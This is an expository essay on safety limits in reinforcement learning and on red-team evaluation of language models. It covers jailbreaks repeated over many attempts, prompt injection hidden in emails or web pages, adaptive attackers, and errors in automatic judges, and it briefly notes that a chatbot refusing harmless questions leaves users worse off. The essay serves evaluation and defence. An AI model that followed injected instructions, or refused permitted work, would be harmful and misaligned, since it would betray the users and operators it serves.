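Bounded noise does not guarantee a safe option either. Wachi, Hashimoto and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Exploration in Reinforcement Learning*, describe an agent that may incur a cost of at most 0.1 at the next step when every available action has a cost of 0.5. Their method, MASE, assumes that the agent can always make an emergency stop before a violation, which ends the episode and returns the agent to a safe starting point. This assumption is reasonable for a delivery robot on a pavement but not for a plane about to land.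 The paper leaves the case of Mars rovers and other machines far from help to future work.

Even where safe policies exist, finding a good one can be hard. *Anytime-Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) studies limits on the running total that must hold at every moment with probability 1. It proves that computing even an approximately optimal policy is NP-hard in general, so no efficient method is known for all cases. The problem becomes much easier if the agent may exceed the limit slightly. A 4% allowance, for example, lets an agent with a limit of 25 reach 26. For a wide class of costs, an efficient algorithm can then find a policy that earns at least as much as the best policy under the original limit.

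### The price in reward

The left-right agent loses nothing under the stricter limit because it can control its damage exactly, but the delivery robot with two routes can no longer use the high street.

Zhou and colleagues measured the trade-off in a driving simulator. They compared their method with Recovery RL, which switches to a separate recovery policy when it predicts danger.

| Method | Task reward | Collisions per episode | Lane-departure cost |
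|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted penalty in the reward | 159.42 | 0.55 | 63.03 |
| Recovery RL | 124.80 | 0.24 | 33.35 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 83.17 | 0.078 | 13.04 |

The new method had two thirds fewer collisions than Recovery RL but earned a third less reward, which the paper calls a small decrease. A collision ends the episode, so about one episode in 13 still ended in a crash. The reward figures come from only three training runs and vary widely. On the company's driving data, a variant of the method reduced the collision rate by just 2% and harsh braking by 38% compared with Recovery RL, while the cars travelled further.

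*Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* reports worse results for navigation. It tested five standard algorithms on Safety-Gymnasium tasks with the usual limit of 25 and measured the mean cost of the worst tenth of episodes. This mean was 4.4 to 18.2 times the limit, although the highest value comes from a single training run. On the PointGoal1 task, the three algorithms with the most reward exceeded the limit even on average. One algorithm met the average limit, with a mean cost of 19, but its worst tenth of episodes averaged 139, and it earned only 2.9 points of reward, compared with about 25 for the best.

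The paper then tried four stricter approaches on PointGoal1, including a budget counter modelled on Sauté RL and two kinds of CVaR limit. None brought the worst tenth within the limit. As the pressure to avoid cost increased, reward fell towards zero because the robots gave up the task, but cost in the worst tenth stayed above about 130.

Running tasks, in which a simulated animal or walker commits a violation whenever it exceeds a speed limit, gave the opposite result. On the two tasks with the worst tails, several methods brought the worst tenth of episodes within the limit on violations and kept most of the reward. One of these methods was an ordinary average limit set lower than the real one, the remedy that defenders of averaging recommend. According to the paper, tail control works when the policy can reliably produce episodes that are both safe and rewarding. A runner can do this by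 going slightly slower. A robot crossing a field of hazards may have no such option, or may not have learned it.

### Too few breaches to learn from

Strict limits make breaches rare, which leaves few examples to learn from. This shortage already hampers learning from a 0/1 cost, and it also affects CVaR. *BCPPO* (2026) notes that training signals based on the highest-cost episodes can become noisier in inverse proportion to the size of the tail. Using the worst hundredth of episodes instead of the worst tenth can therefore make the signal ten times as noisy.

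Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, argue that safety training can undermine itself in this way. Many methods learn to predict how close the system is to a violation. One such predictor estimates

F = E[γ^N],

where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is a number slightly below 1. If γ is 0.99, a violation 100 steps away gives a value of 0.37, and one 1,000 steps away gives 0.00004. A safer policy makes the quantity smaller and leaves fewer violations from which to estimate it. Yang and colleagues prove that the relative error, averaged over possible samples, is at most

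|ln γ| × σ / √K + (ln γ)² × σ² / γ^μ,

where μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of N and K is the number of sampled episodes. Increasing μ from 100 to 1,000 multiplies the second term by more than 8,000, even if σ stays the same. Under further assumptions, σ rises as well. The predictor then misjudges which situations are safe, and the policy that relies on it gets worse.

A larger upper bound does not prove a larger error, so the argument depends largely on experiments. Yang and colleagues trained agents on 14 Safety-Gymnasium tasks. Without a remedy, violations made up less than 1% of the stored training data on nearly all of them. The predictor's errors were widely spread on the four tasks where the researchers examined them, and the policy's cost kept spiking late in training.

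Their remedy is a second policy that tries to cause violations while staying close to the first. When more than 95% of recent situations are safe, the second policy starts collecting half of the data. The algorithm reweights its data to correct for the difference between the two policies. Adding the second policy produced about ten times as many violating samples on most tasks. Averaged over all 14 tasks, the method had the lowest cost of the nine methods compared and nearly the highest reward.

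This result casts doubt on the view that the navigation task itself prevents safe episodes with a useful amount of reward. Yang and colleagues report near-zero cost on PointGoal1 too, with reward comparable to or higher than that of the other methods they tested. Because costs cannot be negative, if a policy's mean cost is 2.5 or less, the worst tenth of its episodes must average 25 or less. If their policies keep costs this low under the evaluation used in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail*, the earlier failures came from the methods tested and not from the task.

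Yang and colleagues make clear that deliberate violations are acceptable only in a simulator. On a real pavement, a robot following the second policy would seek out pedestrians and crowd them. Sootla and colleagues consider violations nearly impossible to avoid when an agent learns without a model, so they try to limit them. Their method, Simmer, starts training with a very small safety budget and gradually raises it towards the real limit. In their experiments, smaller budgets usually led to smaller bursts of cost, and raising the budget gradually could reduce violations during training.

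### Certainty inside a model

A proof that a policy is safe with probability 1 concerns the environment described in the proof. Castellano and colleagues show how much depends on that description. For each situation s and action a, they calculate the smallest remaining budget with which the agent can still be certain of staying within its limit:

k(s, a) = max over possible next situations s′ of [ damage(s, a, s′) + min over a′ of k(s′, a′) ].

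Here damage(s, a, s′) is 1 if the move could cause damage and 0 otherwise. The agent is safe as long as it never takes an action that needs more budget than remains. The formula contains no probabilities, so a one-in-a-million accident counts as much as a likely one, provided the agent knows it can happen.

To find out what can happen, the agent tries every action in every situation many times. Castellano and colleagues regard this as an advantage of strict limits, because detecting that an event is possible takes fewer samples than estimating its probability accurately. But the guarantee assumes a known minimum probability for every possible event, as *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) notes in its overview of such methods. With 1,000 situations, 10 actions and a minimum probability of 1%, about 2,000 samples of each action in each situation are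 enough to discover every possible event with 95% confidence. If one dangerous event has a probability of one in a million, those 2,000 samples will miss it 99.8% of the time, and the method will then certify the action that causes it as safe.

MASE has a similar condition. It estimates the cost of each action with a margin of error and permits an action only if the estimate plus the margin is within the limit. If the limit is 0.35, it rejects an action with an estimated cost of 0.3 and a margin of 0.1. The formal problem requires safety with probability 1, but the guarantee holds only with high probability, and only if the margins are valid. In the paper's tests on grid worlds and Safety Gym, MASE had no safety violations, even during training.

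Tests without a breach cannot prove that a policy will stay within its limit in every episode. If each of the five Sauté policies breached its limit once in 1,000 episodes on average, there would still be about a 61% chance of seeing no breaches in all 500 test episodes.

Mestres and colleagues bound the error in a chance constraint rather than claim certainty. If training begins with a safe policy, each later policy exceeds the permitted breach probability by no more than an error term, with high probability. Part of that term comes from bias in the training algorithm's estimates, and more data does not remove it. The rest is sampling error, which shrinks slowly as the number of episodes grows. Suppose the permitted breach probability is 5%, and the designer wants to keep the sampling error within one percentage point throughout 1,000 updates with 95% confidence. One of the theorem's two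 conditions then requires about 200,000 episodes per update, and the other becomes harder to meet as the neural network grows.

The designer can compensate for a known error by tightening the constraint by the same amount. Mestres and colleagues also transferred their policies from simulation to a humanoid robot and a small drone without further training, and the drone flew between waypoints without colliding. They state that this implementation does not meet some of the theorem's assumptions. The theorem's breach probability also refers to the environment that supplied the training episodes, which was a simulator.

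## The case for scoring the worst of repeated attempts

A limit on the breach probability works when chance decides which episodes occur, but a chatbot's users choose their own episodes. Someone who wants a forbidden answer and gets a refusal can send the request again, or have a program send it a thousand times. One success is enough, and the earlier refusals don't offset it. Many people who test language models therefore make several attempts on each test case and count the case as a failure if any attempt succeeds.

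A second reason does not depend on a persistent attacker. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, point out that test sets usually contain hundreds or thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If one query in a million draws out dangerous instructions, a test of 1,000 queries will almost certainly miss the behaviour, but a billion queries will produce it about a thousand times.

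The single-attempt average still describes the risk for someone who asks once. The objection is that developers also use it for the other two situations.

### Success at k attempts

Suppose an attempt scores 1 if it draws out the forbidden behaviour and 0 if it does not. The attack success rate at k attempts takes the highest score among k attempts on each test case, then averages over the n cases:

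ASR@k = (1/n) × Σ_i max(B_i1, …, B_ik),

where B_ij is the score of attempt j on case i. When k is 1, this is the ordinary average. For larger k, a refusal can no longer offset a success on the same case. Different cases can still offset each other, because the last step is an average. A model that always fails on 2% of cases and never on the rest scores 2% at every k.

If each attempt on a case succeeds with probability p, independently of the others, all k attempts fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

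P(at least one success in k attempts) = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if each attempt has a probability p of 1% of succeeding, an attacker has about a 60% chance of success within 90 attempts and 98% within 400. For any p above zero, the chance of success approaches 1 as the number of attempts, k, grows. A language model never rules a text out completely, so almost any model would score close to 100% if k were large enough. A score at k attempts therefore means little unless k is reported with it.

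### Why real scores rise more slowly

The security company Gray Swan tested Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025 with attacks that had already worked on several models. According to the system card, Anthropic's published report on testing the model, the attacks succeeded in 4.7% of cases with one attempt, 33.6% within ten and 63% within 100. If every attempt on every case had a 4.7% chance of success, the formula would give 38% within ten attempts and 99% within 100.

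We should expect this kind of gap if some cases are riskier than others. The curve 1 − (1 − p)^k flattens as p grows, so its average over unequal risks is lower than its value at the average risk. Further attempts at a case that has already failed, or that has no risk, don't increase the number of failed cases.

Suppose 37% of the cases have no risk and the other 63% have a risk of 7.5% per attempt. The scores would then be 4.7%, 34% and 63%, almost exactly the published ones, yet no case would have the average risk of 4.7%. We can't establish from three scores that the risks are split this way, and the scores would also rise more slowly if the attempts closely resembled each other.

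Gray Swan's newer benchmark, built with the UK and US government AI testing institutes and several developers, shows the same pattern. Its 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks test prompt injection, in which an attacker hides an instruction in material that a model reads while working, such as an email. The table compares the formula with results for several models from Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.

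| Model | Benchmark | Success at one attempt | Number of attempts (k) | Formula with equal risk | Reported success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 4.7% | 10 | 38% | 33.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | Older | 4.7% | 100 | 99% | 63% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Newer | 0.5% | 15 | 7.2% | 5.5% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Newer | 0.2% | 15 | 3.0% | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Newer | 3.1% | 15 | 38% | 20.0% |

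The gaps for the two newer Claude models remain after allowing for rounding in the single-attempt rates. Scores on the older and newer benchmarks are not comparable, so the table does not measure progress from Opus 4.5 to Opus 5. The Claude models ran without additional safeguards, while the other developers' models ran on public services that may have had some. In its September 2026 card, Anthropic calls Claude Fable 5.1 its most robust model so far on the newer benchmark. The prompt injection tests in that card allow for a safeguard that can pass a request to Opus 4.8, so they do not measure Fable 5.1 alone.

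Risk can be far more concentrated than these scores suggest. In another of Anthropic's tests, an automated attacker made 200 attempts on each of 14 scenarios in which Opus 5 operated a computer. It succeeded in 0.54% of attempts, or about 15 out of 2,800. All the successes were in one scenario, where the success rate was about 7.5%. If the risk had been equal across scenarios, the successes would have been spread over about nine of them.

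Counting attempts and counting scenarios can also lead to different conclusions about whether a safeguard helps. In a coding test with 40 scenarios and 200 attempts on each, a safeguard that inspects incoming material reduced the share of attempts that succeeded against Claude Mythos 5 from 0.45% to 0.41%, but the number of scenarios with at least one success rose from 8 to 11. Each percentage corresponds to only about 35 successes, so the changes may be due to chance.

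### Forecasting more attempts on the same cases

The scores for Opus 4.5 don't show how often an attacker would succeed with more than 100 attempts. If the 37% of cases without a success by then have no risk, the score will stay at 63% however long the attacker continues. But those cases may have a very small risk instead. The share of cases without a success fell from 66.4% at ten attempts to 37% at 100, and if it falls by the same factor again, the score at 1,000 attempts will be about 79%.

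Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) propose a forecasting method called SABER in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*. They assume that the risk p varies between cases according to a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1. The distribution has two parameters, α and β, and a mean of α/(α + β). When α is small, many cases have risks close to zero.

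A case with risk p survives N attempts with probability (1 − p)^N. Averaging this over the Beta distribution gives

E[(1 − p)^N] = Γ(α + β) × Γ(β + N) / [Γ(β) × Γ(α + β + N)],

where Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that are not whole. For large N, this is close to a constant times N^(−α). With equal risks, the share of surviving cases would shrink by the same factor at every attempt. Here it shrinks by the same factor each time the number of attempts grows tenfold. If α is 0.4, that factor is about 0.4.

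The evaluator makes n attempts on each case, counts the successes, and finds the α and β under which those counts are most likely. The version of the method that usually performed best then starts from the measured score at n attempts:

ASR@N ≈ 1 − (1 − ASR@n) × (n/N)^α.

For example, if attacks have succeeded on 60% of cases after 100 attempts and α is 0.3, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is 80%.

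Feng and colleagues tested SABER on 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, using three kinds of attack, two models (Llama-3.1-8B and GPT-4.1-mini) and two automatic judges. They made 100 attempts per request and used them to forecast the score at 1,000. Across the 12 combinations of attack, model and judge, the forecasts differed from the measured score by 1.66 percentage points on average and by 6.05 at most.

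A simpler method was off by 12.04 points on average. It takes each request's observed success rate as its true risk per attempt, p, and computes the chance of at least one success in N attempts as 1 − (1 − p)^N. It therefore predicts that a request with no successes in 100 attempts will never succeed. But a request with a true risk of 0.5% per attempt has a 61% chance of producing no success in 100 attempts and a 99% chance of producing at least one in 1,000.

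SABER can also estimate how many attempts an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. In one combination, it forecast that attacks would succeed on 95% of requests after 466 attempts, and the actual number was 484. In another, it forecast 382 and the actual number was 320.

The experiments also give a reason not to rank attacks by their success rates on a single attempt. Against GPT-4.1-mini, one attack had a lower success rate than another with a single attempt but a higher rate with 15.

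These forecasts are good, but they were tested only on models that resist attacks poorly. The measured scores at 1,000 attempts ranged from 72% to 100%, so the experiments do not show how well the method would work on a model like Opus 5, where attacks succeed in very few cases. Feng and colleagues add that α and β are specific to one combination of requests, attack, model and judge. The forecast may no longer hold if any of these changes.

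### Forecasting failures among many queries

SABER forecasts what happens when an attacker keeps trying the same cases. A developer preparing to release a model also needs to know about queries that nobody has tested. Jones and colleagues estimate how bad the worst of these will be.

Jones and colleagues measure, for each test query, the probability that the model's response shows the unwanted behaviour. This probability can be above zero even if the model refused every time in testing. They convert each probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises with p. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest values in big samples, suggests that the highest scores often lie close to a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the share of queries that score at least as high. They fit this line to the ten highest scores and extend it to rarer queries.

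Suppose that in a test of 1,000 queries, the tenth-highest probability is 0.1% and the highest is 1%. The tenth-highest marks the top hundredth of queries, and the highest the top thousandth. Between them, −ln p falls by a third, from 6.9 to 4.6. If the trend follows a straight line, −ln p falls by a third of its current value with each tenfold increase in the number of queries. The worst query in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 4.6%, and the worst in 100,000 about 13%.

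The main experiment used 100,000 generated requests for information about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. Jones and colleagues took samples of 100 to 1,000 requests and forecast the highest probability of a harmful answer to any single request among 10,000 to 90,000 others. They tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the versions of both from before safety training. To avoid generating billions of responses, they mostly calculated the probability of one specific harmful answer directly from the model.

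The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was 1.7 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, a factor of about 50. A comparison method that fits a bell curve to all the scores, not just the highest, had an average error of 2.4, a factor of about 250. It also underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the straight-line method. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they can lead a developer to release an unsafe model.

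A factor of 50 is still large for a release decision, since it could turn an acceptable one-in-a-million risk into one in 20,000. But many of the probabilities were extremely small, and the average absolute error was below two percentage points. In a more realistic test, the researchers sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained useful information. The average error was 17 percentage points, and in 75% of cases the method correctly predicted whether the worst query would succeed in more than half of its attempts.

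The researchers also forecast the probability that at least one of n queries produces the behaviour when the model answers each once:

1 − (1 − p_1) × (1 − p_2) × … × (1 − p_n).

This is the earlier formula with a separate risk for each query. The result can be high even if no single query is dangerous by itself. If each of 500,000 queries has a one in 500,000 risk of a violation, the chance of at least one violation is about 63%. When the test had 1,000 queries, estimates of this chance were off by a factor of about 20 on average.

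The method assumes that future queries resemble the test queries. Jones and colleagues did not study attackers who adjust their requests to the model, or users who find new purposes for it. The forecasts also depend on only ten observations, so a different sample of test queries can change them noticeably. The simulated deployments had at most a thousand times as many queries as the test, far fewer than the billions that motivate the method.

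### When the maximum collects the judge's mistakes

Evaluators with thousands of responses usually use an automatic judge to decide whether each one is harmful. Scoring the worst of k attempts then picks up the judge's errors as well as the model's. If the judge wrongly flags a harmless response with probability f, and its mistakes are independent, a model that never does anything harmful will still appear to fail with probability 1 − (1 − f)^k. Nguyen and colleagues calculate that an error rate of 1% would mark about 39.5% of cases as failures after 50 attempts and 63% after 100.

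They also tested Llama 2-7B, a small open model from 2023, by sending it 50 harmful requests 100 times each without changing the wording.

| How the researchers judged success | Requests with a success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|
| No listed refusal phrase in the response | 100% |
| Classifier trained on human preferences | 80% |
| Language model with written scoring instructions | 50% |
| Informal inspection by one author | About 42% |

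Some responses that contained no refusal phrase were incoherent text with a few words from the request. The 42% is rough because one person produced it without formal criteria. But in the main benchmark, which used one response to each of the same requests, none of the three automatic methods found a success. More than half of the 100% is therefore probably judging error, though much of the rise from zero to 42% appears to be real.

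*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compares automatic judges with human labels for more than 6,000 responses to attacks on four open models. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, the judges were right only slightly more often than chance. The test was harder than judging all responses, because the researchers labelled only those that another automatic judge, StrongREJECT, had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals that any judge would classify correctly. But the flagged responses are the ones that determine a score at k attempts. Combining several judges did not solve the problem, because they tended to make the same mistakes.

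The paper proposes correcting the reported success rate by multiplying it by the judge's precision, the share of flagged responses that are actually harmful. With a reported rate of 80% and a precision of 40%, the corrected rate is 32%. In one comparison, the attack that relied most on repeated sampling had the highest reported rate and the lowest corrected rate.

This correction can lower the rate too much when the judge has flagged several responses to the same request. If five flagged responses each independently have a 40% chance of being harmful, the probability that at least one is harmful is 92%, and the corrected rate would be 74%, not 32%. But a judge that misinterprets a request will probably repeat its mistake across responses, so the true rate could lie anywhere between the two. The paper advises evaluators to collect several flagged responses per request instead of stopping at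 the first, which makes it more likely that at least one is a real success.

Some of the disagreement is about what counts as harm. In *What Counts as Attack Success?*, Wan, Alvarado Garcia and colleagues (2026) applied eight evaluators to the same responses from two models under one attack. The success rates ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. By one evaluator's labels, Llama 2 was significantly less vulnerable than Llama 3, while another's leaned the other way. One of the researchers labelled the responses by hand and found little difference between the models, with rates of 4.2% and 5.0%. The eight evaluators agreed on 928 of the 1,040 responses. The 112 disputed responses have a limited effect when each request gets one response, but if the worst of 100 responses is scored, a single disputed one can decide the result for that request.

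Judging errors do not justify testing only one attempt. Beyer, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Sampling-Aware Adversarial Attacks Against Large Language Models* that evaluators who check only a model's most likely response overestimate its robustness. Adding repeated sampling to existing attacks raised their success rates by up to 37 percentage points with the same amount of computation, and could change which model looked safest. They compare attacks at equal computation because more attempts raise the success rate of any attack.

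They used StrongREJECT as the judge because it was designed to produce few false alarms. But *A Coin Flip for Safety* later examined responses that StrongREJECT had flagged, and human labellers considered many of them harmless. Some of the 37 points may therefore also be due to judging errors.

The problem is smaller when the forbidden behaviour is an action a program can check. In its browser test of Opus 4.5, Anthropic used another language model to judge whether each attack had worked, and acknowledged that this could produce false alarms. For Opus 5, a program inside the test environment did the checking instead. A program can verify that a file is missing or that money has moved more easily than it can verify that a chatbot's advice is dangerous.

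### Known attacks and attackers who adapt

The 2.0% for Opus 5 comes from a fixed set of attacks. Anthropic warns that such sets can give "a false sense of security", because a model may resist every known attack and still be vulnerable to a new one. The formula 1 − (1 − p)^k also assumes that p stays the same across attempts. For an attacker who learns from each refusal, p rises from one attempt to the next, so the formula's result can be too low.

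Anthropic therefore also uses automated attackers that improve with practice. In the coding test, the attacker succeeded in 13 of 40 scenarios (32.5%) against Opus 5 with extended thinking, although only 0.56% of its attempts worked. The 32.5% rate is far above 2.0%, but the tasks were different and the attacker had 200 attempts per scenario instead of 15, so adaptation explains only part of the difference. The attacker had trained on the same scenarios against earlier models, and one trained against Opus 5 might have done better.

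An adaptive attacker can still be too weak to reveal many of a model's vulnerabilities. When Anthropic tested Opus 4.5 with extended thinking on computer use, no attack succeeded in 200 attempts at each scenario. Anthropic then planned stronger attacks. In the same kind of test on the next model, Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported a success rate of 17.8% with one attempt and 78.6% with 200. The increase could reflect a weaker model, a stronger attacker, or both.

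Anthropic considers its adaptive tests harsher than reality because real attackers usually do not know the details of the system, and repeated attempts make them more likely to be noticed. The risk of being noticed is a reason to choose k according to how many attempts an attacker can make before the operator intervenes. That works for a person who keeps sending requests from one account. It is harder to apply to prompt injection, since an attacker can hide one instruction on a public web page and wait for thousands of agents to read it. Each reading is another attempt, but no single user sees more than one.

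## When slack in one run may pay for a breach in another

An average over runs gives little protection against an attacker who chooses the runs. Most deliveries and chats involve no attacker, and there the dispute is about whether a careful run makes up for a harmful one. A careful run can make up for extra tyre wear in another run, but not for a pedestrian's broken hip. To tell such cases apart, we can ask what must be true for a swap between runs to leave the harm unchanged.

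### What a swap assumes

Take two runs with costs C₁ and C₂, and let h₁ and h₂ be the functions that turn each cost into actual harm. Now move t points from run 2 to run 1. The average stays the same, but total harm stays the same only if

h₁(C₁ + t) − h₁(C₁) = h₂(C₂) − h₂(C₂ − t).

This holds for all starting costs and all values of t only if both functions are straight lines with the same slope. Each point of cost must add the same harm in either run, whether it is the first point or the hundredth, and each point of slack below the limit must reduce harm by that same amount.

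Adding the two harms together also assumes that one person's relief can offset another person's injury, that a later run can remedy the harm from an earlier one, and that the runs in the average are the ones that will actually happen.

**A shared unit.** Suppose the delivery robot gets one point for each second of crowding and one for each doorway it scuffs. Twenty fewer scuffs then offset twenty more seconds of crowding. If people mind a second of crowding five times as much as a scuff, the total points stay the same but the harm rises by the equivalent of 80 scuffs. The problem is worse for learned harm scores for chatbots, because nobody knows how much harm a point on one prompt represents compared with a point on another.

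**Harm in proportion to cost.** Let harm be C²/100, so that long episodes of crowding are disproportionately frightening. One breach of 100 points now does 100 units of harm, and ten of 10 points do 10 units between them. The robot's ten deliveries, nine at 10 points and one at 150, average 24 points and 23.4 units of harm. A robot that scores 30 on every delivery does 9 units of harm each time. With a limit of 25 on the average, the more harmful robot passes and the milder one fails. For a squared harm function we can say exactly what the average misses:

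E[C²] = (E[C])² + variance of C,

and for the ten deliveries the variance accounts for three quarters of the harm. The designer can repair this by averaging the harm instead of the seconds, provided someone knows the function. It may also curve the other way. A robot's first horn blast at night wakes the street and the next nine add little, so ten blasts in one night are better than one blast on each of ten nights.

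**Slack that reduces harm.** With a second bad delivery, the eleven runs total 390 points, an average of 35.5. The operator can bring the robot back within the limit by sending it on five empty trips round the depot yard, which lowers the average to 24.4 (390 divided by 16). The empty trips make no pedestrian safer. A chatbot that refuses harmless questions builds up the same kind of slack and leaves its users worse off.

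Slack in one run can make up for a breach in another if the same person experiences both, or if the operator compensates the person who bears the breach. If the robot crowds a shopkeeper for 48 seconds on Monday and 2 on Tuesday, she is crowded for an average of 25 seconds a day. If it crowds her for 48 seconds every day and her neighbour for 2, the average is also 25, but she doesn't benefit from her neighbour being crowded less. The operator could pay her for the difference, but it has to actually do so, because its ability to pay leaves her no better off.

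Slack in one run can make up for a breach in another when the harm is reversible. If a robot blocks a doorway for ten minutes on Monday and keeps it clear on Tuesday, little is lost. But if the robot breaks a customer's hip on Monday, a safe run on Tuesday doesn't undo the injury. Irreversible harm can also prevent the later runs that would have provided the slack. For example, a robot with a 10% chance of driving into a canal on each delivery has only about a 35% chance of completing ten deliveries.

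Slack in one run may offset a breach in another only if nobody chooses where the breaches fall. Suppose a robot delivers to a hundred addresses, and its violation score is always 100 at one of them and zero at the rest. With equal deliveries to each address, the average is 1. A customer with a grudge can raise it to 100 by sending every parcel to the bad address. Less obviously, a company whose average is below the limit may allow more breaches on the street where residents complain least.

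### Engine credits, radiation doses and hidden failures

Regulators outside AI have long let good results offset bad ones, and their rules show which of these conditions they are willing to do without.

The US Environmental Protection Agency runs a scheme of averaging, banking and trading for the diesel engines in tractors and construction machines. A manufacturer declares an emission limit for each family of engines. Families that are cleaner than the standard earn credits, which the manufacturer can use for dirtier families, keep for later years or sell to a competitor. The regulation (part 1039 of title 40 of the Code of Federal Regulations) computes them as

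credits in kg = (standard − family limit) × number of engines × average power × useful life / 1,000,

with emissions in grams per kilowatt-hour, power in kilowatts and useful life in hours. Suppose the standard is 0.4 and a family of 10,000 engines, each of 100 kilowatts with a life of 8,000 hours, emits 0.3. It earns 800,000 kg. A family of 5,000 engines at 0.5, each twice as powerful, uses up exactly that amount.

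The unit is sound because the credits count kilograms of one pollutant and manufacturers may exchange them only within defined groups of engines. The formula also prevents the empty-trip trick, since an engine that nobody buys earns no credits. The scheme does less to ensure that slack reduces harm. A manufacturer earns credits even for an engine it would have built clean anyway, and another engine family may then pollute more than it could have without the scheme.

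The larger difficulty is where the harm falls. Nitrogen oxides and soot do much of their damage nearby, so a clean tractor in Iowa does not help somebody who lives beside a dirty excavator in Houston. Location would matter much less for carbon dioxide, which mixes through the whole atmosphere. The regulation limits the problem by capping how dirty any one engine family may be, however many credits its maker holds.

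Radiation protection follows a different plan. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends that a worker's dose not exceed 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year, averaged over defined five-year periods, and that no single year exceed 50. It set these figures in 1990 and kept them in its 2007 recommendations. Consider three workers:

| Dose in each of five years (mSv) | Average | Highest year | Verdict |
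|---|---|---|---|
| 45, 15, 15, 15, 10 | 20 | 45 | Pass |
| 60, 10, 10, 10, 10 | 20 | 60 | Fail on the single year |
| 25, 25, 25, 25, 25 | 25 | 25 | Fail on the average |

Workers can use slack from one year in another within the five-year period, but they can't use a colleague's. Authorities differ on how much flexibility they allow between years. The European Union's 2013 directive sets a limit of 20 mSv for every year, but lets national authorities allow up to 50 mSv in special circumstances if the five-year average stays within 20 mSv a year. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's general limit is 50 mSv a year, with no limit on the five-year average.

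The ICRP averages doses on the explicit assumption that, at low doses, the added risk of cancer is proportional to dose. It puts that risk at roughly 4% per sievert for adult workers, so 100 mSv adds about 0.4% whether it comes in one year or five. On that assumption alone, the 50 mSv cap would be unnecessary. But the ICRP also halves the risk per unit of dose when it extrapolates from high doses and dose rates to low ones, so it does not expect risk to stay proportional at higher doses. The cap limits the harm if risk starts to climb faster at a lower dose than expected.

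Cancer is not reversible, and a year of low exposure does not remove the dose received in a year of high exposure. Averaging doses over years is still defensible, I think because the rule spreads a small risk to one person over those years and limits that person's total. That reason would narrow the condition about reversibility.

The problem is more acute for aircraft regulators, because a fleet can have an excellent average while one aircraft in it is dangerous. The US Federal Aviation Administration's rule *System Safety Assessments* (2024) keeps a limit on average risk: any combination of failures that could be catastrophic must be "extremely improbable", in practice no more than one in a billion per flight hour. The International Federation of Airworthiness derives that number from a target of less than one accident per 10 million hours for all systems together, divided equally among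 about 100 conditions that could each cause a fatal accident. This division already prevents some offsetting, since a very reliable rudder doesn't permit riskier engines.

The 2024 rule adds limits for *latent* failures, which nobody detects when they occur. Suppose a backup valve can fail silently, and the chance that it has already failed is 1 in 100,000 on an average flight. The main valve fails 5 times per 100,000 hours, and losing both is catastrophic. The average risk is 0.00001 × 0.00005, or one in two billion per hour, which is within the limit because the backup works on almost every flight. But passengers on an aircraft whose backup has failed face a risk of 1 in 20,000 per hour, or 1 in 2,000 on a ten-hour flight.

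For catastrophes that need only two failures, one of them latent (hidden), the FAA therefore requires the remaining risk to be "remote" once the latent failure has happened. MathPages, a website of mathematical essays, gives the figure as 1 in 100,000 per hour, so the risk in the example is five times too high. The latent failures may have a combined probability of at most 1 in 1,000. MathPages points out that this limit applies to the last flight before an inspection, when a latent failure is most likely, not to the average over the interval between inspections.

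The limit on the average still applies alongside these limits. A design exactly at both has an average risk of about five in a billion per hour, five times the allowed average. The rule also forbids any single failure from causing a catastrophe, however unlikely that failure is and however reliable the rest of the design is.

The FAA had proposed a limit of 1 in 1,000 for all significant latent failures. The avionics maker Garmin objected that this would apply even where an accident would require three or four more failures besides the hidden one. The less strict final rule asks manufacturers to eliminate significant latent failures where practical and otherwise to shorten the time they stay hidden. A manufacturer can skip this step by showing that the aircraft meets the average limits even assuming the latent failure has already occurred, so flights without the failure don't lower the calculated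 average risk.

| Condition | Engine credits | Radiation doses | Average aircraft risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared unit | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Harm in proportion to cost | Roughly, depending on local air | Assumed at low doses | Yes, for the chance of one kind of accident |
| Slack reduces harm | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Same people, or compensation | No, for local pollution | Yes | No |
| Reversible | Partly | No | No |
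| Nobody chooses where breaches fall | No | Partly, since employers assign the work | Yes, with sabotage left out |
| Added limit | Cap on each engine family | 50 mSv in any year | Limits on latent failures; no catastrophe from a single failure |

None of the three meets every condition, and each pairs its average with a limit of another kind. That second limit does not always make up for the conditions the average fails to meet. The cap on each engine family still allows the excavator's neighbour to be exposed to emissions as high as the cap. The aircraft rule excludes sabotage from its definition of external events, so its probabilities do not cover deliberate attempts to crash the aircraft.

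### Whether one person's relief can pay for another's harm

Several of the conditions are undisputed. Even someone who cares only about total harm has no reason to add quantities in different units, ignore a nonlinear harm function or count empty trips. The disagreement is about harms that fall on different people.

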